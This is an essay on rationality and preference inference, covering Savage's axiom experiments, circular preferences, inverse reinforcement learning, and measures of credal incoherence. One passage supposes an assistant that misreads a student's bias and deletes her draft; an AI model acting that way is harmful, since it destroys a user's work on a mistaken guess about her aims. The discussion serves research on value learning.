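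Itzhak Gilboa, an economist and decision theorist, calls a person's behaviour irrational if she would be embarrassed by it after seeing it analysed. The analysis can point out what her choices imply, but it must not add new information about the world. If she understands it and is happy to go on as before, her behaviour is rational for her, even if it breaks an axiom that economists favour. Gilboa thinks the distinction is useful in practice because we can hope to change embarrassing behaviour by teaching people decision theory, whereas a good theory of how people behave will have to include the behaviour that doesn't embarrass them.

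But embarrassment depends on more than the quality of someone's reasoning. A shy person may be embarrassed because a professor disagrees with her, and a stubborn person may never be embarrassed. Someone who cannot follow the analysis will not be embarrassed by it, so she will pass the test even if she reasoned badly.

People may also keep a belief that they would not defend. Stich describes an experiment in which psychologists asked people to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, and gave them false reports of how well they were doing. The psychologists then told each person that the reports were false, and showed them the instruction sheet on which the reports had been fixed in advance. People who had received good reports still rated their ability more highly than people who had received average ones. Few of them would have claimed that an invented score was evidence of skill. In a version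 of Wason's card task, Wason and Johnson-Laird found that some people uncovered a card that refuted the rule they were testing, agreed that it did, and still insisted that they had not needed to look at it.

### Two experiments on revising choices

Economists have tried tests of this kind on an axiom that Leonard Savage proposed in the 1950s. The axiom says that if two options give the same result in some circumstances, then what that result is should not affect which of them we prefer. The French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in which many people break it. We can present them as lotteries with 100 tickets:

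| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Option B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Option C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| Option D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer A to B, because A makes them rich for certain. The same people often prefer D to C, because the chances of winning are nearly equal and D's prize is much larger. But A and B give the same result on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. If we ignore those tickets, A is identical to C, and B to D. According to Savage's axiom, anyone who prefers A to B should therefore prefer C to D. Savage first made the popular choices himself. He then set out the lotteries this way, decided he had made a mistake, and changed his mind.

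In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Slovic and Tversky investigated whether other people would do the same. They gave students choices like these, presented the case for the axiom to those who had violated it, and let them choose again. Most kept their original choices. Slovic and Tversky also found many violations among students who had read arguments for and against the axiom before choosing.

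Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, got a very different result. They first asked participants which of several rules they wanted their choices to follow. The rules included axioms such as Savage-style independence and transitivity. Participants had reason to answer carefully, because the computer might apply a rule they had picked to choices that affected their pay. Most people picked most of the axioms, and far fewer picked rules that contradicted them, so they were not just agreeing to every rule they were offered. The participants then chose between lotteries. When their choices broke a rule they had picked, Nielsen and Rehbeck pointed out the conflict and let them change the choices, give up the rule, or leave everything as it was. Many changed their choices to fit the rule, and they did so more often than they gave up the rule.

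The order of events may explain much of the difference. Slovic and Tversky's students had not said they accepted the axiom. When they read the argument for it, they learned that their choices conflicted with Savage's view, and they could reasonably decide he was wrong. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants found that their choices conflicted with something they themselves had endorsed.

If a participant then changes her choices, we have good grounds for saying that she made a mistake by her own standards. Those grounds would be weaker if she only wanted to look consistent or please the experimenters, but she could also have looked consistent by dropping the rule. A participant who keeps her choices after understanding the argument may still be wrong, as may the people who stood by their answers in the card task. But we can no longer say that she merely slipped, so to criticise her we have to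 argue that the axiom is correct.

It is harder to justify saying that someone has reasoned badly when she violates Savage's axiom than when she violates the conjunction rule. Someone who prefers A can explain that if she chose B and drew ticket 1, she would have given up a certain million, and that she would find this worse than winning nothing in a lottery she would probably have lost anyway. Someone who bets on T&F instead of T can offer no comparable reason, because whenever a bet on T&F wins, a bet on T would also have won.

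### The inner rational agent

Some economists assume that people who revise their choices reveal what they really wanted all along, and use this idea to decide what would make people better off. They treat a person's inconsistent choices as the product of stable, consistent preferences combined with psychological errors, and try to work out what she would have chosen without the errors.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this assumes a fully rational agent inside each of us, who has consistent preferences but cannot always act on them because the psychology surrounding her is faulty. They find no evidence in psychology for such an agent. Suppose someone in a cafeteria takes cake when it is at the front of the display and fruit when that is at the front. She could notice everything on display, remember all she knows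 about nutrition, have perfect self-control, and still fancy whichever she sees first. She would not have miscalculated or forgotten anything. The economist assumes that she must have a settled preference between cake and fruit, and that the arrangement of the display conceals it.

The objection limits what we can conclude from Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment. A participant who changes her choice to fit a rule may be forming a new preference, so we need not suppose that she already had it when she first chose.

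But we can still say that she made a mistake, because she had endorsed a rule, her choices broke it, and she changed them once she noticed. This judgment relies only on attitudes she expressed during the experiment. The cafeteria customer has not endorsed a rule against letting the display determine what she chooses. Until she does, an economist who calls her choices an error is relying on his own view of how she ought to choose.

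## Why choices alone cannot separate error from unusual aims

A cafeteria customer who takes cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of the display, may have no settled preference between them, or she may consistently want to keep the queue moving. Someone who sees only what she takes cannot tell which is true. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued that this difficulty is general, because we can find aims that make sense of any choices, however erratic they look.

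### Maurice's holidays

Broome illustrates the problem with Maurice, who compares three ways of spending his holiday, two at a time:

- offered Rome or mountaineering, he prefers Rome;
- offered home or Rome, he prefers to stay at home;
- offered mountaineering or home, he prefers mountaineering.

If we write ≻ for "is preferred to", his preferences form a circle, like those of the renter with three houses:

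home ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home

Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, sets out what Maurice might say in his defence. If he stays at home when he could have gone mountaineering, he will look like a coward. If he stays at home when he could have gone to Rome, he will not. He therefore regards these as two different outcomes, and ranks four outcomes instead of three:

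home (instead of Rome) ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home (instead of mountaineering)

The circle has disappeared, although Maurice makes exactly the same choices as before.

Redescriptions like this are often fair. In an example Mamou takes from Amartya Sen, a guest chooses one of two desserts and leaves the other for her host. She would take a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple, but between the two apples she politely takes the small one. Her preferences are circular if we describe the outcomes only by the fruit she eats, but not if we add that taking the big apple in the last choice would leave her host the small one.

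But we can remove every circle in this way. Suppose we describe each outcome by both what someone chose and what he turned down. Maurice's three choices then involve six different outcomes, because "Rome when he could have stayed at home" differs from "Rome when he could have gone mountaineering", and so on. No outcome appears in more than one choice. Transitivity applies only when two choices have an outcome in common, so his choices cannot violate it. The renter could defend her circle of houses in the same way, even if she had just been careless. Broome calls this the emptiness problem.

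Transitivity still applies to Maurice's list of four outcomes. It requires him to prefer staying at home after turning down Rome to going mountaineering. But nobody could offer him that choice, because if mountaineering is available, staying at home means turning down mountaineering. The requirement therefore constrains a preference he cannot act on, without restricting his actual choices.

### A judgement about reasons

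Broome uses the emptiness problem against followers of David Hume, who thought that no preference is irrational in itself, not even a preference for the destruction of the world over a scratched finger. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), he describes a moderate Humean as someone who agrees with this but adds that some *combinations* of preferences are irrational, such as those that violate transitivity. To stop transitivity from becoming empty, she has to put some limit on redescription. Broome suggests two ways of doing so:

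- We could count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other.
- We could let people distinguish outcomes however they like, but require them to be indifferent between two outcomes unless some difference makes it rational to prefer one.

Either way, we have to decide which differences can justify a preference. Maurice is consistent if looking like a coward is a good enough reason to care how he came to stay at home; otherwise, his preferences are circular. Broome concludes that calling preferences inconsistent involves a judgement about reasons, which a Humean cannot make because she thinks preferences need no justification. If he is right, the line between structural and substantive rationality is less sharp for preferences than it first appears.

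The philosopher James Dreier tried to defend the moderate Humean view by asking Maurice to imagine an impossible choice between going mountaineering and staying at home instead of going to Rome. If Maurice would prefer to stay at home, he cares about the difference between the two ways of staying at home, and his preferences are rational. If he had not noticed the circle in his preferences, or had noticed it and did not care, they are irrational.

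Mamou objects that Dreier's test can fail people whose preferences seem just as reasonable as Maurice's. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice, but for other reasons. She loves skiing and loves Rome even more, but she gets homesick in Rome if she knows she could have stayed at home. For her, we need to divide Rome into two outcomes. Nothing suggests that she would rather stay at home than go skiing, whatever the alternative had been. Dreier could widen his test to cover her, but people would then have to consider many choices that they could never face.

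Mamou's own defence of the moderate Humean is that decision theory applies only once someone has described the options. The theory assumes that the description includes everything the agent cares about, but provides no way to choose the description. Tversky and Kahneman's well-known problem about a disease that threatens 600 people shows why the description matters. People usually prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving all 600. But they also usually prefer a one-third chance that nobody will die to the certainty that 400 will die. The options are the same in both cases if we count only deaths and probabilities. To call people inconsistent, we have to assume that they care only about these, and not also about, for example, the difference between saving people and letting them die.

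This shows that Broome's conclusion is slightly too strong. A critic can ask whether Maurice cares about looking like a coward, and call him inconsistent only if he doesn't, without deciding whether he should care. This is a judgement about Maurice's reasons as he sees them, and a Humean can accept it. However, the critic cannot tell from his choices whether he cares, because he would make the same ones whether he was afraid of looking like a coward or had merely lost track of his preferences.

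### Policies, rewards and planners

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general version of this claim. Their subject is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer program observes what people do and tries to work out what they want. They describe a person with three mathematical objects:

- A **policy** π gives the action that the person takes in each possible situation.
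- A **reward function** R says how much she wants to take each action in each situation, on a scale from −1 to 1.
- A **planner** *p* turns any reward function into a policy. It contains all her rationality and all her biases.

A planner *p* and a reward function R together explain a person's behaviour if *p*(R) = π, where π is her policy. An observer wants to find the right pair because the reward function represents her aims and the planner shows where she goes wrong in pursuing them. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows her whole policy, so he can predict everything she will ever do.

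We can see the problem by looking at a single choice. At four o'clock, the traveller can leave for the station or stay on the sofa with her novel, and she stays. At least four pairs explain this:

| Planner | Reward for leaving | Reward for staying | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | 0 | 1 | She stays |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | 0 | −1 | She stays |
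| Indifferent: stays whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | She stays |
| Weak-willed: goes on reading a good novel even if leaving has a higher reward | 1 | 0 | She stays |

A friend who wants to help her needs to know which explanation is correct. If she is rational, he should leave her alone. If she is weak-willed, he should take the book away. If she is indifferent, she doesn't care what he does.

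The first three explanations are available for any policy. Let R<sub>π</sub> be the reward function that gives 1 to whatever action the person takes in a situation and 0 to every other action. A planner that always takes the action with the highest reward will produce her policy. If we reverse the sign of every reward, so that her actual actions get −1 and the others 0, a planner that always takes the action with the lowest reward will produce the same policy. An indifferent planner, which ignores rewards, can produce it with any reward function. Her behaviour therefore does not rule out any set of aims.

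Observers of behaviour also face more familiar ambiguities, but these are less serious. Doubling all the rewards doesn't change the person's order of preference, so it doesn't matter which set of numbers we use. If we don't know whether the traveller stayed for the novel or the sofa, we can move the novel to another chair and see where she sits. But no experiment can distinguish between the pairs in the table if they come from complete accounts of her that agree about what she would do in every situation.

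Asking her does not help either, if we treat her answer as just another action. If she says she wanted to catch the train, then on the anti-rational account she says so because it is what she least wants to say. The same problem arises when people change their choices after an experimenter points out a conflict. Their revisions are good evidence about their aims only if we already assume that people revise their choices to get what they want.

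Armstrong and Mindermann also put the point in terms of probability. To judge how strongly a policy supports a hypothesis about someone's reward function, we need to know how likely she would be to behave like this if the hypothesis were true:

P(π | R) = Σ<sub>p</sub> P(π | R, *p*) P(*p*)

The sum runs over all possible planners, so we cannot calculate it without P(*p*), the probability of each planner before we look at the traveller's behaviour. For example, the more common we think weakness of will is, the less strongly her staying at home suggests that she did not want to catch the train.

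An assistant that acts without any such assumption could do a great deal of harm. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem about corrupted reward signals by Tom Everitt and colleagues. The theorem concerns an assistant's regret, which is how much less reward it obtains than it could have. For every policy the assistant might follow, there is some reward function on which its regret is at least half the worst possible regret. The assistant cannot rule out that reward function, because the person's behaviour is compatible with every reward function.

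### Why simplicity does not select the true pair

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue in two steps that this preference does not rule out the anti-rational traveller. They measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

The first step shows that the strange pairs are all about as simple as any pair that explains the person's policy can be. We start with the shortest program that produces a planner and a reward function that together explain the policy. A few extra instructions apply the planner to the reward function, which gives the policy. A few more turn the policy into R<sub>π</sub> and add a planner that picks the action with the highest reward. The resulting program is only slightly longer than the original. We can construct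 the other two strange pairs as easily. This assumes that the programming language can express such operations briefly, which ordinary languages can.

The same method applies to the true pair, whatever it is. We can reverse its rewards and add an instruction that makes the planner reverse them again before using them. The new pair produces the same behaviour and is only a few instructions longer, but according to it the person wants the opposite of everything she really wants.

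The second step, which Armstrong and Mindermann present as a conjecture, is that the true pair is considerably *more* complex than the strange ones. They point out that the true pair has to specify exactly how biased someone is in each situation. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about how to explain the same behaviour. And after thousands of years, nobody has found a simple method for dividing behaviour into aims and errors.

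These arguments show that the true pair is complex, but not that anything simpler would produce the same behaviour. Human behaviour is extremely complicated, and the shortest way to generate it might be to describe what people want and how they think. Similarly, physicists could describe the history of the universe with the law "these events happen", followed by a list of all the events. The list would probably be much longer than a statement of the real laws and initial conditions, so the possibility of such a theory does not stop physicists from discovering those laws.

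Simplicity is an unreliable guide to a person's aims, because which explanation of her choices is shorter can depend on the programming language used to write it. Each explanation pairs a set of aims with a way of acting on them, and the reversed pair flips both. On the usual way of turning simplicity into probability, each extra binary digit in a program halves its probability, so a pair that is ten digits longer is about a thousand times less likely. If the reversed pair is longer because it contains an extra double negative, simplicity might favour the truth quite strongly, but in some languages the reversed pair could be shorter. The difference in length also has nothing to do with what the person wants. Physicists can ignore this problem because a law that contains a double negative makes the same predictions as one without it. A helper who reverses someone's aims will also predict her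 behaviour perfectly, but will then work against her.

### Can ordinary theory-building close the gap?

We constantly judge what other people want and where they have gone wrong, and we often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we must share assumptions we did not learn from observation alone, which they call "normative assumptions". They do not conclude that people's aims are unknowable, and think an observer may need only a few of these assumptions to work out the rest from data.

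Grüne-Yanoff considers a similar argument that explainers must assume rationality. People's observed behaviour always fits more than one set of beliefs and desires, and some philosophers say that only an assumption of rationality can determine which set is right. He replies that theorists in every science have this problem, and that they can deal with it by revising their first assumptions where these fail, as the economist studying a game does. Behaviour in other situations can help them decide which assumptions to change. They also prefer theories that are simple, elegant and plausible, without treating these qualities as norms for the things they study.

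This describes well how we settle many real disagreements, such as whether the lemonade seller had the wrong price in mind. But the method works by ruling out theories that make false predictions, and the reversed theory of the traveller makes a false prediction only when the true theory does too. More observations will not separate the two, and simplicity is at best an unreliable guide.

Grüne-Yanoff's intelligibility requirement does a little better. Under it, a reason explanation must ascribe a general rule of inference, and the indifferent planner has none, since it is just a list of what the traveller does. The rational traveller who wants, in every situation, to do exactly what she does is hardly an improvement, because this only moves the list from her planner to her desires. However, a traveller who acts to frustrate her desires is intelligible in Grüne-Yanoff's sense, because she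 follows a general rule that does not permit every conclusion.

Grüne-Yanoff could avoid the question if explainers only wanted to predict behaviour. In *Preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong distinguishes predicting people from working out their preferences in order to satisfy them. Someone interested only in prediction does not have to choose between theories that make the same predictions. But Grüne-Yanoff is defending explanations that cite people's reasons, and we cannot explain why the traveller missed her train without saying whether she wanted to catch it.

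Grüne-Yanoff can still argue that creatures who consistently acted against their own desires would be very strange, and that we have no reason to think the traveller is one. This seems right, but we bring that assumption to our observations instead of deriving it from them, so he makes the gap sound easier to close than it is. The assumption is close to Davidson's principle of charity. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative", which is slightly misleading, because we can hold beliefs about which aims are likely and what counts as roughly rational without endorsing anyone's reasoning.

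We might also look for evidence inside the person. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and has to call or fold. She has a full house, which only one possible hand could beat. Bob is unlikely to have that hand, judging by the cards alone, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win Bob's money and expect to win because of the cards. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and expect to lose because he seems so confident. Her aims in the two cases are opposite, but she is rational in both.

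If we could read the procedure that Alice follows, we could see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she calls when her chances are good or when they are bad. This would give us evidence about her aims that doesn't come from her choices. But we would first have to know which part of the procedure represents her chance of winning, and the parts of Alice's brain aren't labelled, as the parts of a computer program might be.

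### Inferring preferences from biased choices

Computer scientists usually assume that people are rational apart from random noise. A person is then more likely to take an action the better it serves her aims, though she sometimes takes a worse one. This assumption rules out the anti-rational planner, but it also leads researchers to misinterpret anyone whose errors are systematic. For example, a smoker who wants to quit but smokes every day would seem to prefer smoking to quitting.

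*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) adds a short list of ways people may go wrong. Besides acting with some random noise, a person may have false beliefs or discount the future hyperbolically. In the simplest version, hyperbolic discounting divides a reward's value by one plus the number of days until it arrives. Someone who discounts this way will take $100 today rather than $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 is worth only $55 to her now. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because 110/32 is slightly more than 100/31. When the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

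Their program observes someone walking through a small grid of streets to find a meal. In one case, she starts along the shortest route to a vegetarian café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way. This is odd if she knows the streets and plans rationally, because she would have continued to the café if she preferred it, or gone to a branch of the doughnut shop closer to where she started if she preferred doughnuts. The program can explain her choice as temptation, because she may have set out for the café without foreseeing that she would want a doughnut once she was near the shop. In another case, she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

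The program is then applied to three walks together, two of which end at the doughnut shop and one at the café. It gives a probability of 0.59 that the walker prefers the café. A program that leaves out hyperbolic discounting infers that she prefers doughnuts. When Evans and colleagues showed the same walks to 50 people, 54 per cent thought that she preferred the café. They regard this as support for their approach, but it is weak, because the margin of error was seven percentage points and the result is therefore compatible with an even split. Even strong agreement would show that the program's assumptions about temptation match people's, not that the assumptions are true. Evans and colleagues say that researchers need a better standard than human judgement.

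If we know someone's bias, her aims can even be easier to discover than a rational person's. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person who has to move near a dangerous hole, with a reward on either side. A rational person would move away from the hole whichever reward was larger, so we could not learn from her move which she preferred. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. But if we mistook the optimist for a rational person, no values of the rewards would explain her move, and we would have to dismiss it as noise.

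Mistaking one bias for another can be worse. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who begins a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes too late. She underestimated how long the work would take. An assistant that instead explained her behaviour by hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys long nights of writing, and delete her draft so that she could write it again.

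Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn people's biases from data, without a list drawn up in advance. They trained a neural network to imitate someone's planner, and then searched for the rewards that would make the network produce the behaviour they had observed. Since this cannot work without any assumptions, they began with the assumption that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. But someone could pursue the opposite of her aims in every situation, so this was not enough. They tried adding each of two further assumptions:

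- the person's planning is close to optimal;
- we already know what she wants in *some* situations, and can use these to learn how she plans.

They tested the method on simulated agents with known biases, such as overconfidence and short-sightedness, which moved around a grid to collect rewards. Learning the planner sometimes gave better results than assuming the wrong bias. But the network approximated the exact calculation poorly, and its errors far outweighed the benefit. An exact model of a rational agent did better overall, even though it was slightly wrong about how the agents planned.

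That result may be due more to the networks available in 2019 than to the idea, and better networks might reverse it. But they would still depend on one of the two assumptions. If we assume that people plan almost optimally, we will misunderstand those who plan badly. If we start from situations where we know what someone wants, we must have found that out in some other way. The student's friends would probably find it out by supposing that someone who works on a paper for a month wants to hand it in.

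## Better and worse reasons, better and worse reasoning

Suppose we know what the traveller wanted and believed, and agree that something went wrong. We may still disagree about what kind of fault it was and how serious. She might have fallen short in any of these ways:

- She stays at home to finish her novel, although she has promised to visit her sister. The pleasure of reading is a real reason to stay, but the promise outweighs it.
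- She does not check whether the train is running, because she is wearing her lucky scarf. She treats an irrelevant consideration as a reason.
- She trusts the misprinted timetable and works out correctly that she can leave just before five. She reasons well from a false premise.
- She knows that the platform is always empty when the railway has cancelled the train. She finds the platform empty, concludes that the railway has cancelled the train, and goes home. In fact, she was only early. She reasons badly from true premises.

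Suppose someone keeps reading a novel when she should be keeping a promise. Whether she is irrational depends on what she thinks about her choice. If she agrees that the promise matters more, she is akratic, meaning that she acts against her own better judgment. If she sincerely overrates the pleasure of reading, her attitudes are coherent, and only philosophers who count responding to reasons as part of rationality will call her irrational.

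Similarly, if the traveller honestly believes that the scarf prevents cancellations, her attitudes need not conflict, but she responds badly to her evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats belief in astrology the same way. If the traveller would laugh at anyone else who relied on a scarf, she also breaks a standard she accepts.

It is not irrational to trust a timetable if one has good reason to believe it. But good reasoning cannot make up for an unreasonable premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Ali, who believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly. If Ali also believed that he could not fly, his beliefs would conflict, and he would be irrational in a further way. Yet many epistemologists would deny that his first two beliefs give him a reason to believe that he can fly. Broome pointed out that if beliefs supported whatever follows from them,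 every belief would support itself, since every proposition follows from itself.

Intentions work similarly. In an example adapted from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes this means using a cleaver. Jo is incoherent if she does not intend to use a cleaver, but her plan gives her no reason to use one.

It was irrational of her to go home on seeing the empty platform, because platforms are often empty for reasons other than a cancellation. Her reasoning would have been bad even if the railway had cancelled the train. But her beliefs are consistent with each other, since it could easily be true that cancellations always leave the platform empty, that it is empty now, and that the railway has cancelled the train. Her mistake was inferring the cancellation from the empty platform, and we would not find it by looking for a conflict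 among her beliefs.

Some bad reasons are clearly worse than others. The pleasure of the novel is some reason to stay at home, and would have been a good enough one if she had promised nothing, while the scarf is never a reason at all. It is less obvious whether bad *reasoning* also comes in degrees.

### Is some bad reasoning worse than other bad reasoning?

Grüne-Yanoff says that no norm distinguishes "bad" from "worse" kinds of reasoning. His example is someone who systematically affirms the consequent, inferring "A" from "if A then C" and "C", as the traveller did on the platform. He knows of no norm of rationality by which this person reasons better than someone who follows no rule at all. We can understand the first person and not the second, but he thinks this matters only to people trying to explain what the two reasoners do.

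He needs this claim to answer defenders of the rationality requirement, who can say that the subjects who ignored the 3 in the card task were as rational as their choices allowed. But if he is right, the theory of rationality is of little use in assessing real people. Someone with opinions about who will win the next election, what will happen to the price of oil, and how each depends on the other almost certainly breaks the laws of probability somewhere, and could not remove every conflict if she tried. We would have to put her in the same category as someone whose credences were wildly incoherent.

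The philosopher Lyle Zynda compared coherence to the specification for a cylindrical machine part. No machinist can make a perfect cylinder, but some parts come closer than others, and those work better in the machine. To apply this to credences, we need to know what counts as closer to coherence and why closer is better.

### Ann and Bob

Ann has a credence of 0.6 that the train will be late and 0.5 that it won't. Bob's credences are 0.9 and 0.8. Credences in a statement and its negation should add up to 1, but Ann's add up to 1.1 and Bob's to 1.7, so both are incoherent.

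Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane measure a person's incoherence by how much a bettor could be certain to win from them. Suppose Ann and Bob will each buy a ticket that pays 1 if a statement is true, at a price equal to their credence in it. Ann's credences in *p* and not-*p* add up to 1.1, so she pays 1.1 for a ticket on each. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so she loses 0.1 whatever happens. Bob's credences add up to 1.7, so he loses 0.7.

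The bettor could take more from Ann by selling her larger tickets, so the measure has to correct for the size of the bets. One way is to divide the loss by the total amount the tickets could pay, which here is 2. Ann's degree of incoherence is then 0.05, and Bob's is 0.35.

We can also measure how far someone's credences are from the nearest coherent ones. For both Ann and Bob, the nearest coherent pair is 0.55 and 0.45. Ann would have to lower each credence by 0.05 to reach it, and Bob by 0.35. The sum of the squared changes is 0.005 for Ann and 0.245 for Bob.

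This distance tells us something about accuracy. The Brier score measures how inaccurate credences are by taking the difference between each credence and the truth (1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one), squaring the differences, and adding them up. A lower score is better:

| Credences in *p* and not-*p* | Score if the train is late | Score if it is not late |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
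| Bob: 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Nearest coherent pair: 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.605 |

Moving to the coherent pair would lower Ann's score by 0.005 and Bob's by 0.245, whether or not the train is late.

These improvements equal the squared distances, as a graph can show. If we plot each pair of credences as a point, the coherent pairs form a straight line between (1, 0), where *p* is true, and (0, 1), where it is false. The shortest path from Bob's point to the line meets it at a right angle. By Pythagoras' theorem, his squared distance from either end of the line is therefore the squared length of that path plus the squared distance from the meeting point to that end. Moving to the meeting point removes the first part and leaves the second. No other pair of credences would guarantee him a larger improvement, so his degree of incoherence is the amount of accuracy he is certain to be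 missing. Ann is missing accuracy too, but only a forty-ninth as much.

Ann and Bob can also benefit without becoming fully coherent. De Bona and Staffel (2017), in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*, show that some ways of becoming less incoherent are guaranteed to improve accuracy. If Bob goes only halfway to the nearest coherent pair, to 0.725 and 0.625, his certain loss to the bettor falls from 0.7 to 0.35. His Brier score falls by about 0.184, three quarters of the improvement he would get by going all the way.

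Julia Staffel develops this approach in her book *Unsettled Thoughts*. Konek quotes her general strategy in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*. We first identify a value, such as accuracy, that justifies a requirement of rationality. We then find a measure of closeness to the requirement by which people who get closer gain more of that value.

To conclude that Bob is less rational than Ann, we also have to assume that missing a larger guaranteed benefit is worse than missing a smaller one. This assumption is hard to deny, though it is not a theorem. Someone who turns down a free $90 makes a worse choice than someone who turns down a free $1, although both break the rule against refusing free money.

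### Where the measures disagree

Measures of incoherence do not always give the same result. Zynda's own measure is based on which parts of someone's credences are coherent. Ann's credences in *p* and not-*p* are each coherent alone but not together, and the same is true of Bob's, so neither person is more coherent by this measure. Zynda acknowledged that "more coherent" can also mean numerically closer to coherence, and considered both senses worth studying.

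Even measures that take account of the numbers can disagree. Suppose that Carla makes Ann's mistake about four unrelated matters, with a credence of 0.6 in each statement and 0.5 in its negation. Dan makes a larger mistake about just one of them, with credences of 0.7 and 0.6, and is coherent about the rest. With tickets that pay 1, a bettor can be certain to win 0.4 from Carla and 0.3 from Dan:

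| Measure | Carla | Dan | More incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain loss divided by the largest ticket | 0.4 | 0.3 | Carla |
| Certain loss divided by the total of all tickets | 0.05 | 0.15 | Dan |
| Squared distance from the nearest coherent credences | 0.02 | 0.045 | Dan |

Dividing by the total can also make the measure ignore smaller mistakes. Suppose that Dan also makes Ann's smaller mistake about a second matter. A bettor who wants to maximise Dan's rate of loss will bet only on his larger mistake, so his degree of incoherence stays at 0.15, and correcting the smaller mistake would not lower it. This makes it a poor measure of how incoherent someone is overall, although it may be a good way to find their worst mistake.

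There may be no fact about whether Carla or Dan is more incoherent. But all three measures in the table rank Bob as more incoherent than Ann, and Zynda's does not rank Ann as more incoherent than Bob. One clear case like this refutes the claim that violations of a norm of rationality never differ in degree.

### When less incoherence is not an improvement

Someone can become less incoherent and also less accurate. Suppose Bob lowers his credence in *p* from 0.9 to 0.3 and leaves his credence in not-*p* at 0.8. His credences now add up to 1.1, like Ann's. But if the train is late, his Brier score rises from 0.65 to 1.13, because he has given up the more accurate of his two opinions.

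Correcting one conflict can also make someone more incoherent overall. Suppose Eve has a credence of 0.6 that the train will arrive after six. She has a credence of 0.5 that it will arrive by six, 0.5 that it will arrive at six or earlier, and 0.5 that it will not arrive after six, without noticing that these three are the same statement in different words. She then sees that her credences in "after six" and "by six" add up to 1.1, and lowers the second to 0.4. Those two now fit together, but the 0.4 conflicts with the 0.5 she still gives the other two statements. The squared distance between her credences and the nearest coherent set rises from 0.0075 to 0.01.

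The nearest coherent credences may also be the wrong ones to adopt. Konek discusses Joshua, who knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads, but has a credence of 0.2 in heads and 0.2 in tails. The nearest coherent pair is 0.5 and 0.5. Adopting it would lower his Brier score from 0.68 to 0.5 however the coin landed, and nobody could then guarantee him a loss by trading bets with him. But he knows the chances, so he should keep his credence in heads and raise his credence in tails to 0.8, which would give him an expected score of 0.32.

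Moving towards 0.5 and 0.5 could also lead Joshua to make worse decisions. Konek imagines that he has to choose between two options:

| | Heads | Tails | Expected value, given the true chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option F | 3 | 4 | 3.8 |
| Option G | −1 | 6 | 4.6 |

If Joshua decides using his present credence in heads, he chooses G, the better option. If he first raises that credence above one third, he is less vulnerable to a clever bettor but chooses F, the worse option.

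Staffel can accept much of this. She suggests moving directly to the nearest coherent credences only when someone has no information that favours another way of becoming coherent, and she says that her theory is for evaluating credences, not for deciding how to change them. Konek keeps her general strategy but proposes a different measure of practical value. He points out that conspiracy theorists and excellent forecasters may be equally coherent, and so equally safe from guaranteed losses, but the forecasters' credences are much better guides to action. He argues that if we measure accuracy and usefulness for action in sufficiently similar ways, there is always some way of moving towards coherence that is guaranteed to increase both.

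A degree of incoherence therefore measures how bad one fault is, not how good someone's credences are overall. Joshua failed to use his evidence about tails, and he could have become perfectly coherent without correcting that failure.

### Babic's objection from luck

In *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, Babic criticises the attempt to use accuracy to show that less incoherent credences are more rational. He objects that whether one person is more coherent than another can depend on luck. He accepts, however, that becoming less incoherent makes people less vulnerable to certain losses.

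His example involves two people, whom we can call Fay and Gus. They are about to toss a coin whose chance of landing tails, θ, could be anything from 0 to 1. Each of them spreads their credence over the possible values of θ, and we can draw this as a curve. For the credences to be coherent, the area under the curve must be 1. At first:

- Fay's curve is 1/(1 − θ), which has an infinite area under it.
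- Gus's curve is 1/√(θ(1 − θ)), which has an area of π, or about 3.14.

Both are incoherent, but Fay is far worse. They then toss the coin and take account of the result by multiplying the height of their curve at each value of θ by the chance of that result. For tails they multiply by θ, and for heads by 1 − θ. The areas are now:

| | Fay | Gus |
|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | infinite | π |
| If the coin lands tails | infinite | π/2 |
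| If the coin lands heads | 1 | π/2 |

If the coin lands heads, Fay becomes perfectly coherent and Gus does not. Babic thinks this is unacceptable. He argues that if two people respond to the same evidence with equal care, our opinion of which is more rational should not depend on how a coin lands. He calls this requirement comparative consistency.

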